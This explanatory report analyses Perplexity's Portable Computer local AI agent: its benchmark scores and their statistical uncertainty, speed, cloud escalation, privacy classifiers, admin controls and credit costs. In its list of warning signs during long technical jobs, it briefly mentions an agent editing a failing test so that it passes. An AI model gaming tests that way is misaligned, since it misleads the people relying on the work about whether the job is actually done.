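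Even so, 65.1% is well short of a perfect score. *ParseBench* found that current systems tend to be good at some of the five abilities and weak at others, so the average may hide a weakness with, for example, charts or nested tables. Figures that the agent copies from scanned tables are worth checking against the originals.

### Are the token counts per task?

TechSpot reports that Computer used 520,000 tokens on the Local Knowledge Work Bench with Qwen 3.8 27B and 678,000 with PPLX 27B. Neither TechSpot nor other coverage specifies whether these are averages per task or totals for all 53 tasks.

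The token counts are most likely averages per task. If 520,000 were the total for all tasks, each would get only about 9,800 tokens, which is hardly enough to read one ten-page report and write about it, and deep research involves reading many web pages.

Other agents also use hundreds of thousands of tokens per task. Vals AI recorded an average of 1.12 million for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Such counts usually include the whole context each time the harness resends it to the model, so the same document can be counted twenty times or more.

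Most of the 520,000 tokens must be input, because generating that many at 12 tokens per second would take twelve hours. PPLX 27B's extra 158,000 tokens may also be mostly repeated input, which takes little time to process if the engine reuses its earlier work. If a tenth of them were output, generating that tenth would add about 22 minutes to a task.

### What 53 tasks can show

A different set of 53 tasks of the same kind would give somewhat different scores, even if the agents stayed the same. The standard error describes the typical size of that variation. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks each, treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is at most

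√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

The standard error of the difference between Computer and Pi is √[(0.826 × 0.174 + 0.776 × 0.224) / 53], or about 7.7 percentage points. Computer leads by only 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from Pi leading by 10 points to Computer leading by 20.

The formula gives the exact standard error if every task either passes or fails, and an upper limit if tasks can earn partial credit. Perplexity probably gave partial credit, because no whole number of passes out of 53 comes to 82.6%. If so, the standard error is below that limit, but nobody outside Perplexity can calculate it without the scores for each task.

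| Comparison | Gap | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Pi, 53 office tasks | 5.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Computer and Hermes, 53 office tasks | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| PPLX 27B and Qwen 3.8 27B, 53 office tasks | 2.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Computer and Pi, BrowseComp | 16.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Computer and Hermes, ParseBench-100 (if it has 100 pages) | 30.5 points | 6.7 points |

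The leads on BrowseComp and ParseBench-100 can't plausibly be due to chance, but all three gaps on the office tasks could be, including the improvement from Perplexity's extra training.

Comparing the agents task by task could narrow the uncertainty. Both attempted the same 53 tasks, so subtracting Pi's score from Computer's on each one removes the effect of some tasks being harder for both agents. The standard error then depends on how much the differences vary. If the differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 15 / √53, or about 2.1 points, and a 5-point lead would be fairly convincing.

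Comparing the agents task by task helps less if each task is scored only as pass or fail. A lead of about 5 points would then be a difference of three tasks. Even if Computer passed three tasks that Pi failed and the two agents had the same result on all the others, that would be weak evidence that Computer is better, because if the agents were equally good, one of them would win all three by chance one time in four.

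More tasks would also help: with independent runs, distinguishing a score of 82.6% from one of 77.6% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 490 tasks.

None of this addresses bias in the choice of tasks. Perplexity designed both the benchmark and the harness. Build Fast with AI reports that Perplexity trained PPLX 27B on synthetic tasks based on how people use Computer, without real user data. If the 53 tasks come from the same patterns of use, PPLX 27B had an advantage.

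Perplexity said in August that it planned to make the benchmark open source, according to gmagazine, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. Until it does, outsiders can't check how Perplexity graded the work or run another agent on the same tasks.

### Where terminal work shows the limit

The local model's limits are clearest on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In Perplexity's test, Portable Computer completed 59.6% of the tasks with the local model alone, while Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, completed 82.4%. The 22.8-point gap is about three and a half times its standard error. Advice from a cloud model closes only part of the gap.

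Vals AI independently ran the same benchmark with the Terminus 2 harness and got similar results for both models. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* has higher scores for two of the newer frontier models.

| Model | Perplexity | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | – | 10.9% | – |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 59.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.4% | 84.6% | – |
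| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 85.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.6% | – |

In Vals AI's runs, Qwen 3.8 27B failed 37 of the 89 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 11. The gap between the local model and the best cloud model has grown to about 29 percentage points.

Perplexity's harness made little visible difference here. The model scored 59.6% with it, only about one task better than with Terminus 2. The choice of harness changed the BrowseComp and ParseBench-100 results greatly. Perplexity may have run a more heavily quantized copy of the model, in which case its harness made up for some of the lost precision, but a harness can't supply technical knowledge that the model lacks.

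Vals AI's figures are also a reason to be cautious about the developers' own results. Alibaba reported 73% for Qwen 3.8 27B and Nvidia reported about 25% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both roughly 14 points higher than Vals AI measured. Qwen scores higher in both sets of results, and Nemotron's 10.9% in Vals AI's test makes it an even poorer choice for difficult coding.

Comparisons between leaderboards need care. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% with OpenAI's Codex CLI on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, but 57.3% with Codex in Vals AI's runs. Perplexity and Vals AI agree on Qwen and Opus 5, which is reassuring, though it could partly be luck.

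Terminal-Bench 2.1 has also become too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Snorkel AI reports that at least one agent has solved each task, though none has solved them all. The best models scored about 34% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version with 74 tasks, when it was released. GLM 5.2 scored 67.8% on version 2.1 in Vals AI's runs, well above Qwen 3.8 27B, but the Terminal-Bench team lists it at 5.1% on version 3.0. The local model would probably solve very few of the version 3.0 tasks on its own.

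### What independent tests of local agents found

*AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent loses when it moves from the cloud to a personal machine. It took 60 tasks in eight categories from existing benchmarks and ran them with Qwen 3.8 27B in the Pi harness, on a PC with an RTX 5090 and on an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 system with 128 GB of unified memory. It didn't test a DGX Spark or Portable Computer, but the AMD chip has nearly the same memory bandwidth as the Spark.

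Running one task at a time, the local agent completed 35 of the 60 tasks on the RTX 5090 and 31 on the AMD machine. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cloud model, the same harness completed 50 and 47, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Flash is not among the strongest cloud models, so stronger ones would probably complete more.

The gap between 35 and 31 is weak evidence of a difference between the two machines, because repeated runs on the RTX 5090 differed by up to 6 tasks out of 60 with the same setup.

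Results varied much more by type of work:

- **Local files:** The local agent completed 9 of 12 tasks on both machines. These involved analysing and combining documents, spreadsheets and archives.
- **Finding information online:** It completed 7 of 10 on both machines.
- **Calculation and system tasks:** On the RTX 5090 it matched the cloud model, with 5 of 8 calculation tasks and both system tasks.
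- **Complex terminal work:** It completed 4 of 12 on the RTX 5090 and 5 of 12 on the AMD machine, while the cloud model completed 11 and 10.

On the RTX 5090, that leaves 8 successes among the 16 office, multimedia and scientific tasks. Creating and editing office documents may therefore be less reliable than Perplexity's 82.6% suggests. Pass-or-fail grading partly explains the difference, because a spreadsheet with one wrong column gets no credit.

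The local agent was also slow. On tasks that every setup completed, it averaged 7 minutes on the RTX 5090 and 15 on the AMD machine, compared with about 2 minutes for the cloud model on either machine. These averages leave out many of the hardest tasks. Across all 60 tasks, including failures, the local agent took about 17 minutes per task on the RTX 5090 and 31 on the AMD machine. A Spark should process long inputs faster than the AMD chip but generate text at about the same speed.

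Running eight tasks at once cut successes on the RTX 5090 from 35 to 12. The tasks shared one pool of memory for context, and 32 failed because it ran out. The AMD machine had more memory and avoided those errors, but 20 tasks ran past the two-hour limit. Han and Saikumar recommend running one task at a time when reliability matters, which is good advice for Portable Computer too.

They also recommend testing local agents on the user's own work. A user might give the agent ten jobs that have already been done and compare its results with the originals. This test can quickly expose a serious weakness, but it can't prove reliability, because ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

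### What hands-on use shows

Independent reviews of Portable Computer itself are scarce. HotHardware and Quijano both promised hands-on articles in August, but neither appears to have published one. Build Fast with AI calls its article a review and gives the agent 8.3 out of 10, but it relies on Perplexity's figures and describes no tests of its own.

More useful reports come from people who have used the original Qwen model in other software. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the developer Willison (2026) describes running it on a DGX Spark and a MacBook Pro. Using Pi with the model on the Spark, he asked how user authentication worked in one of his software projects. The agent read several files and gave an answer he called "very solid". It then wrote and tested a program that converted the session record into a readable document.

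Both jobs suit a local agent because one needed information already in the files and the other had a result that was easy to check.

Willison's main complaint was how much the model reasons by default. Asked to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for a 3,223-token drawing. With reasoning off, it finished in just over two minutes, but the bicycle frame had the wrong shape. Asked for a simple circle, it produced an elaborate animation after several minutes.

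He recommends starting with little or no reasoning, but some jobs need more. When he had the model build a web page that draws labelled boxes on a photo, the page worked after a single request with full reasoning, but put the boxes in the wrong place without it. If Portable Computer offers a reasoning setting, a low level makes sense for sorting and short summaries, and a higher one for code and calculations.

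A developer on the blog Pedal Assist Coding had a similar experience on a Mac Studio with an M2 Ultra chip. The results were good, but some work took 15 to 20 times as long as with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. That Mac has almost three times the Spark's memory bandwidth, so a Spark is unlikely to be much quicker.

### Signs that a task is too much for the local model

**The local model performs worse when an answer depends on too much text at once.** The decline starts at about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 150 pages of 500 words each. A 24 GB card may run out of memory at around 115 pages. The size of the folder matters less than how much of it the agent has to compare. The agent can summarise twenty reports one at a time, but finding every contradiction between them is much harder, because there are 190 possible pairs and a short note on each report may omit the sentence that conflicts with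 another report.

Small differences in reliability add up over long technical jobs, such as moving a project to a new framework, recovering a damaged system or tracing a bug through several programs. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 30-step job 55% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. Real agents correct some of their errors, but a weaker model corrects fewer.

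Warning signs during such a job include an error that returns after two attempted fixes, changes to files unrelated to the problem, and an agent editing a failing test so that it passes. Splitting the work into parts that a person can check separately sometimes helps. If the agent fails even on a small part with clear instructions, more time is unlikely to help.

**The answer depends on current information.** On its own, the model has no information from after its training, such as today's exchange rate, a recent change in tax law or the latest version of a software package. Without a web search, it may give an outdated answer with no warning. The local model can still do the rest of the work if the user supplies the missing facts, for example by saving the current tax rules in the folder with the investor's documents.

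**The result would come too late.** A half-hour task can run overnight but is too slow to use during a meeting. Timing a small part of a large job first helps estimate the total. If one report takes 6 minutes, a folder of 200 will take about 20 hours. Corrections add to the total. An agent that needs three attempts at 20 minutes each takes an hour, plus the time someone spends checking the first two.

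## How a step is sent to the cloud and what it costs

When a step is too hard for the local model, Portable Computer can get advice from a frontier model in the cloud. The files and tools stay on the device, and the cloud model receives only the text that the user agrees to send. In Perplexity's own test, advice from Claude Opus 5 raised the local model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 59.6% to 73.0%, at an estimated $0.415 per task.

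### From the local model to the cloud and back

Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a program that stopped working after a software update. In this invented example, the escalation would go as follows:

1. **The user enables escalation.** It is off by default, so until then the agent has only the local model to rely on.
2. **The local model judges that it needs help.** After two failed repairs, it writes a question that includes the error message and forty lines of code.
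3. **A classifier checks the outgoing text.** This small model looks for personal information, such as names and account numbers. Here it finds a database password that the local model copied along with the code.
4. **The user reads the text and approves or refuses the transfer.** The approval covers this question only. If the agent has another question ten minutes later, it has to ask again.
5. **The cloud model replies with advice.** It can't open files or run commands. The local model reads the advice, edits the program and runs the tests.

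Tom's Guide points out that users don't have to write rules about which steps may go to the cloud, because the agent decides when to ask. NVIDIA says more than 15 cloud models are available.

The second step is the weakest because a local model that doesn't detect its mistake won't request help and may confidently finish the job with a wrong answer. An instruction such as "ask for advice if the same test fails twice" gives it a clearer signal than its own judgement.

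The advice also depends on what the local model includes in its request. If the request omits the line that causes the error, even a much stronger cloud model may suggest the wrong fix. A longer request makes a correct fix more likely but reveals more of the project.

### What the cloud model can still infer

A question can reveal sensitive information even after names and numbers are removed. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Its local model replaces every hospital name, stock level and priority with a placeholder before sending the question to a cloud model. The question still reveals that someone is rationing medical supplies, which could point to an emergency that the authority hasn't announced.

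Wang and colleagues measured this kind of leak on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budget allocation, financial modelling and Python coding. A smaller model queried DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which then had to guess both the task's setting and the operation the user wanted. The table shows the range of results across three smaller models.

| What the cloud model received | First guess correct on both setting and operation | Cloud tokens per task |
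|---|---|---|
| The original task | 95–98% | 0.49–0.65 million |
| The task with sensitive values removed | 93–96% | 0.34–0.39 million |
| The task hidden among 20 decoys | 3–4% | 11.4–12.7 million |
| A different task with the same solution | 0% | 2.31–2.52 million |

The last row is PriCon, the method Wang and colleagues propose. It turns the task into a mathematical problem, then sets that problem in an unrelated story. The hospital question might become one about finding the cheapest routes through several communication networks. The smaller model keeps a record of what each element stands for, so it can translate the solution back.

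All four approaches solved every part of every task, so the disguise did not reduce accuracy, but it used about four to five times as many cloud tokens as sending the original task. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that suit the method. It would not suit a question about the side effects of a particular drug, for instance, which makes no sense without the drug's name. One of the three "local" models was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI offers only through the cloud, so the test was largely a simulation of using a local model.

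Perplexity hasn't described any such disguise in Portable Computer. Its classifier looks for personal details (the second row of the table), so a user should assume the cloud model will understand what the task is about. In the tax example, a question about "fund A" and "fund B" would still reveal that someone is comparing investment fees.

A user who wants to hide the subject but doesn't mind revealing the type of calculation can refuse the transfer and ask the agent to rephrase its question in general terms. When PriCon stopped at the neutral mathematical version, which mentions "demand groups" and "resources" instead of hospitals and medicines, the cloud model's first guess at the setting was right only 1–3% of the time, but it still recognised the operation in about half the cases.

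### Who can forbid a transfer

The approval prompt lets the user decide whether to send a step to the cloud. In August 2026, Computerworld reported that Aman Mahapatra and Justin Greis criticized this arrangement, arguing that administrators need a way to forbid transfers altogether. Perplexity replied that escalation is off by default and that each approval covers a single action.

Perplexity's answer deals with accidental transfers, but it doesn't help a company whose employee turns escalation on and approves a question containing a client's confidential plans. The employee may be in a hurry, or may not know that a contract forbids sending the material to outside services. Frequent prompts make such approvals more likely. If ten tasks a day each needed five consultations, the employee would have fifty texts to read.

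A week after Portable Computer came out, Perplexity introduced the kind of controls the critics wanted, but for Hybrid Compute, a feature for Macs. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and inspect a full record of what leaves each device. Perplexity doesn't appear to have announced the same controls for Portable Computer. In its description of the app from early September, NVIDIA mentions only the request for permission.

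Until that changes, a company that needs a firm ban has to enforce it outside the app. It can block the machine's internet access at the firewall, but this also disables web search and the connectors. Blocking only Perplexity's addresses is less drastic but may interfere with sign-in and updates.

Enterprise contracts can also include terms under which Perplexity retains no data after a transfer, according to Nuñez. For other accounts, Perplexity's Jon Staff pointed to an incognito mode and a setting that opts out of training. A company that wants no data retained from steps sent to the cloud should ask whether the contract terms also bind the provider of the cloud model.

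### Hybrid Compute starts from the other end

Hybrid Compute, which Perplexity launched on 1 September 2026, also divides a task between a local model and a frontier model. But its tasks start in the cloud, where the frontier model plans the work and hands the private parts to a subagent on the user's Mac.

| | Portable Computer | Hybrid Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Where a task starts | On the device | In the cloud |
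| What plans the task | The local model | A frontier model |
| What moves between them | Hard steps go up to the cloud | Private steps come down to the device |
| What costs credits | The steps sent to the cloud | The cloud model's planning and delegation |
| Hardware | Nvidia machines, and some AMD ones | Macs with Apple silicon and macOS 15 or later |
| Company-wide policy and audit record | Not announced | Yes |

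If Hybrid Compute finds personal data in the files a task needs, the user can split the task between local and cloud models or upload everything anyway, according to Android Authority's *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI* (2026). The local models are Google's small Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B and a version of the Qwen model that Perplexity trained further. The cloud models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

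Starting in the cloud helps because a frontier model is better at planning a long job. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, describes MinionS, an earlier system that divides work in a similar way. A cloud model splits a question about long documents into small subtasks, and a local model works through them in parallel. MinionS kept 97.9% of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o at less than a fifth of the cost.

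The disadvantage is that the cloud model has information about the task from the beginning. In one Perplexity demonstration, a lawyer updated a draft brief using privileged case files on a Mac while a cloud agent searched public case law. Perplexity says that only anonymised legal questions left the machine. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such questions could still reveal the type of case and the argument the lawyer was preparing. With Portable Computer, the lawyer could update the whole draft locally and look up the public cases separately.

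#### Is it the same classifier?

The classifier in Hybrid Compute is called PII-Tracer, after "personally identifiable information". Perplexity's Secure Intelligence Institute developed it, and the company has released it as open source, according to Cult of Mac. Passwords and other credentials, payment card numbers and government IDs get the strictest treatment.

Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* is probably the same classifier under a technical name. According to its model card, it has about 600 million parameters and gives each token one of 37 labels. One label is for ordinary text, and the rest are for nine categories of information. The categories are people, account numbers, private web addresses, dates, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, secrets and other personal information. Each has four labels, which mark the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item that is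 only one token long. A separate output rates how sensitive the whole conversation is.

Perplexity hasn't confirmed that Portable Computer uses this classifier, but it probably does. The two products came out a week apart, and the classifier would do the same job in both. Besides Perplexity's version for Apple silicon, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, there is one for vLLM, which runs on Nvidia hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, the classifier would take up about 0.6 GB, small enough to fit beside the main model. However, staff described it only as part of the Mac app.

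Whichever classifier Portable Computer uses, text that it doesn't flag may still be unsafe to send. None of the nine categories clearly covers an unannounced merger or a new product design, since "secrets" here probably means passwords and access keys. The overall sensitivity rating might catch such material, but the person approving the transfer is a better judge of it. To test the check, a user can put an invented name and card number in a file, ask the agent to get advice on it, see whether a warning appears and then refuse the transfer.

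### What Perplexity charges

Steps sent to the cloud cost credits, at 100 credits to the dollar. Perplexity's help page on credits gives these typical ranges for Computer, the cloud version:

| Type of task | Credits | Price | Perplexity's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100–350 | $1.00–3.50 | Summarise an earnings call and highlight the risks |
| Complex | 350–950 | $3.50–9.50 | Compare competitors' prices and features |
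| Heavy | 875–2,275 | $8.75–22.75 | Create a pitch deck with market sizing and financials |
| Mega | 2,400–9,800 | $24–98 | Build an analytics dashboard and collect competitor data |

The same page also lists a much lower range for light tasks, 15 to 70 credits, with no explanation of the difference. The ranges are for whole tasks in the cloud, so a single question from Portable Computer should normally cost less.

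The Max plan includes 10,000 credits a month, Enterprise Max 15,000 and Enterprise Pro 500. Pro includes only a one-time bonus of 4,000, which expires after 30 days. If the credits charged match Perplexity's cost estimate for the benchmark, a task with an adviser would use about 42. The monthly allowance would cover about 12 such tasks on Enterprise Pro and 240 on Max.

Perplexity charges as much for poor advice as for good advice. It restores credits when a task fails because of an error on its side, but not when the user dislikes the result. It also doesn't restore credits already spent on a task that the user stops midway.

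Pro subscribers who run out of credits have to buy more before they can use the cloud again. An optional auto-refill buys credits when the balance falls below 500 on Pro or 2,500 on Max. It is best to set the monthly limit when turning on auto-refill, because an agent that keeps asking for advice can spend money while making little progress. The Usage menu in each task shows how many credits that task has used.

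It is unclear whether a web search from Portable Computer uses credits. Searches in Perplexity's ordinary search product use none, but work in Computer does. Comparing the credit balance before and after one search would show which rule applies.

### Is the adviser good value?

Perplexity's Terminal-Bench 2.1 figures let readers compare the adviser with simpler ways of spending the same money. The local model in these figures is Qwen 3.8 27B, and the cost covers only cloud work.

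| Setup | Tasks completed | Cloud cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | $0 |
| Local model with Opus 5 as adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 |
| Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 |

Using Opus only as an adviser closes about 59% of the gap between the local model and Opus, and costs 64% as much as using Opus throughout. That is expensive for advice alone. Each question probably has to include a lot of background, and Opus may reason at length before it answers.

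Now suppose a user ignores the adviser and picks tasks at random to send entirely to Opus, leaving the others to the local model. The cost of the adviser would pay for sending this share of the tasks:

0.415 / 0.65 = 64%

The expected score is then

0.64 × 82.4% + 0.36 × 59.6% = 74.2%.

Random choice therefore does about as well as the adviser for the same money. The 1.2-point difference is only about one task out of 89 and is well within the 4.7-point standard error of the adviser's score, so it doesn't show that the adviser is worse. But there is also no sign in these figures that the adviser gets a better score for the money.

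A user who can check the results can do better than random choice. The local model would attempt every task first, and Opus would redo the 40.4% that failed. At the average price, this would cost $0.26 per task, and the combined score should be at least as high as Opus alone. The real cost would be higher, because the failed tasks are probably harder than average. The 60% saving is at the lower end of the 60–80% that Saad-Falcon and Narayan report for sending easy questions to local models and hard ones to the cloud, but their questions needed only a single reply. Redoing failed tasks also works only if the user can reliably spot failures, for example with software tests.

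Both alternatives give Opus the whole task, including any files it needs. With the adviser, the files and tools stay on the device, and Opus receives only the questions that the user approves. That makes the adviser useful for work on a confidential program or a client's accounts. For public data or an open-source project, it makes more sense to try the task locally and send it to the cloud if the local model fails.

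### How many tasks repay a DGX Spark

A Spark pays for itself if the cloud work it replaces costs more than the machine and its running costs. The number of tasks needed is

(price of the machine + subscription) / (cloud cost saved per task − electricity per task).

The 128 GB Spark costs $6,995. A Pro subscription at $20 a month adds $720 over three years for someone who wouldn't otherwise subscribe. Electricity adds little to the cost. A comparable AMD machine took about half an hour per task in Han and Saikumar's tests. Even if a Spark drew the full 240 W of its power supply for that long, it would use 0.12 kWh, which would cost 2.4 cents at an assumed 20 cents per kWh.

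The table uses the middle of Perplexity's price range for light and complex tasks.

| What each local task replaces | Saving per task | Tasks needed by an existing subscriber | Tasks needed with a new Pro subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complex Computer task at $6.50 | $6.48 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| A light Computer task at $2.25 | $2.23 | 3,100 | 3,500 |
| A terminal task by Opus at $0.65, if the local model always succeeds | $0.63 | 11,200 | 12,300 |
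| The same, if Opus has to redo the 40.4% that fail | $0.36 | 19,200 | 21,200 |
| The same, with Opus as adviser and no repeats | $0.21 | 33,200 | 36,600 |

The purchase can make sense for office work. An existing subscriber who gives the Spark four light tasks every working day would recover its price in about three years, assuming that the local results are good enough to use and that Perplexity's higher prices for light tasks are correct. At 15 to 70 credits per task, the number of tasks needed to recover the price rises from 3,100 to about 17,400.

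For most people, the savings on terminal work are too small to justify the expense. With the adviser, a new subscriber would have to run more than 33 tasks a day for three years to break even, which would keep the Spark busy for almost 17 hours a day. Anyone who also reran the failed tasks with Opus would save less than four cents per task.

Max subscribers get 10,000 credits a month and unused credits expire, so moving work to a Spark saves them money only if they would otherwise use more than that. They can check by looking at how many credits they have left at the end of the month. Switching to Pro would save more, at $180 a month, which would pay for a Spark in about 39 months if the user needed few cloud credits afterwards.

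Running a task at home costs much less for someone who already has a suitable graphics card, because there is no machine to pay off. An RTX 5090 running at its full 575 W for 17 minutes, its average time per task in the same tests, uses about three cents of electricity. Even a light task at the lowest price on Perplexity's help page, 15 cents, would be cheaper to run at home.
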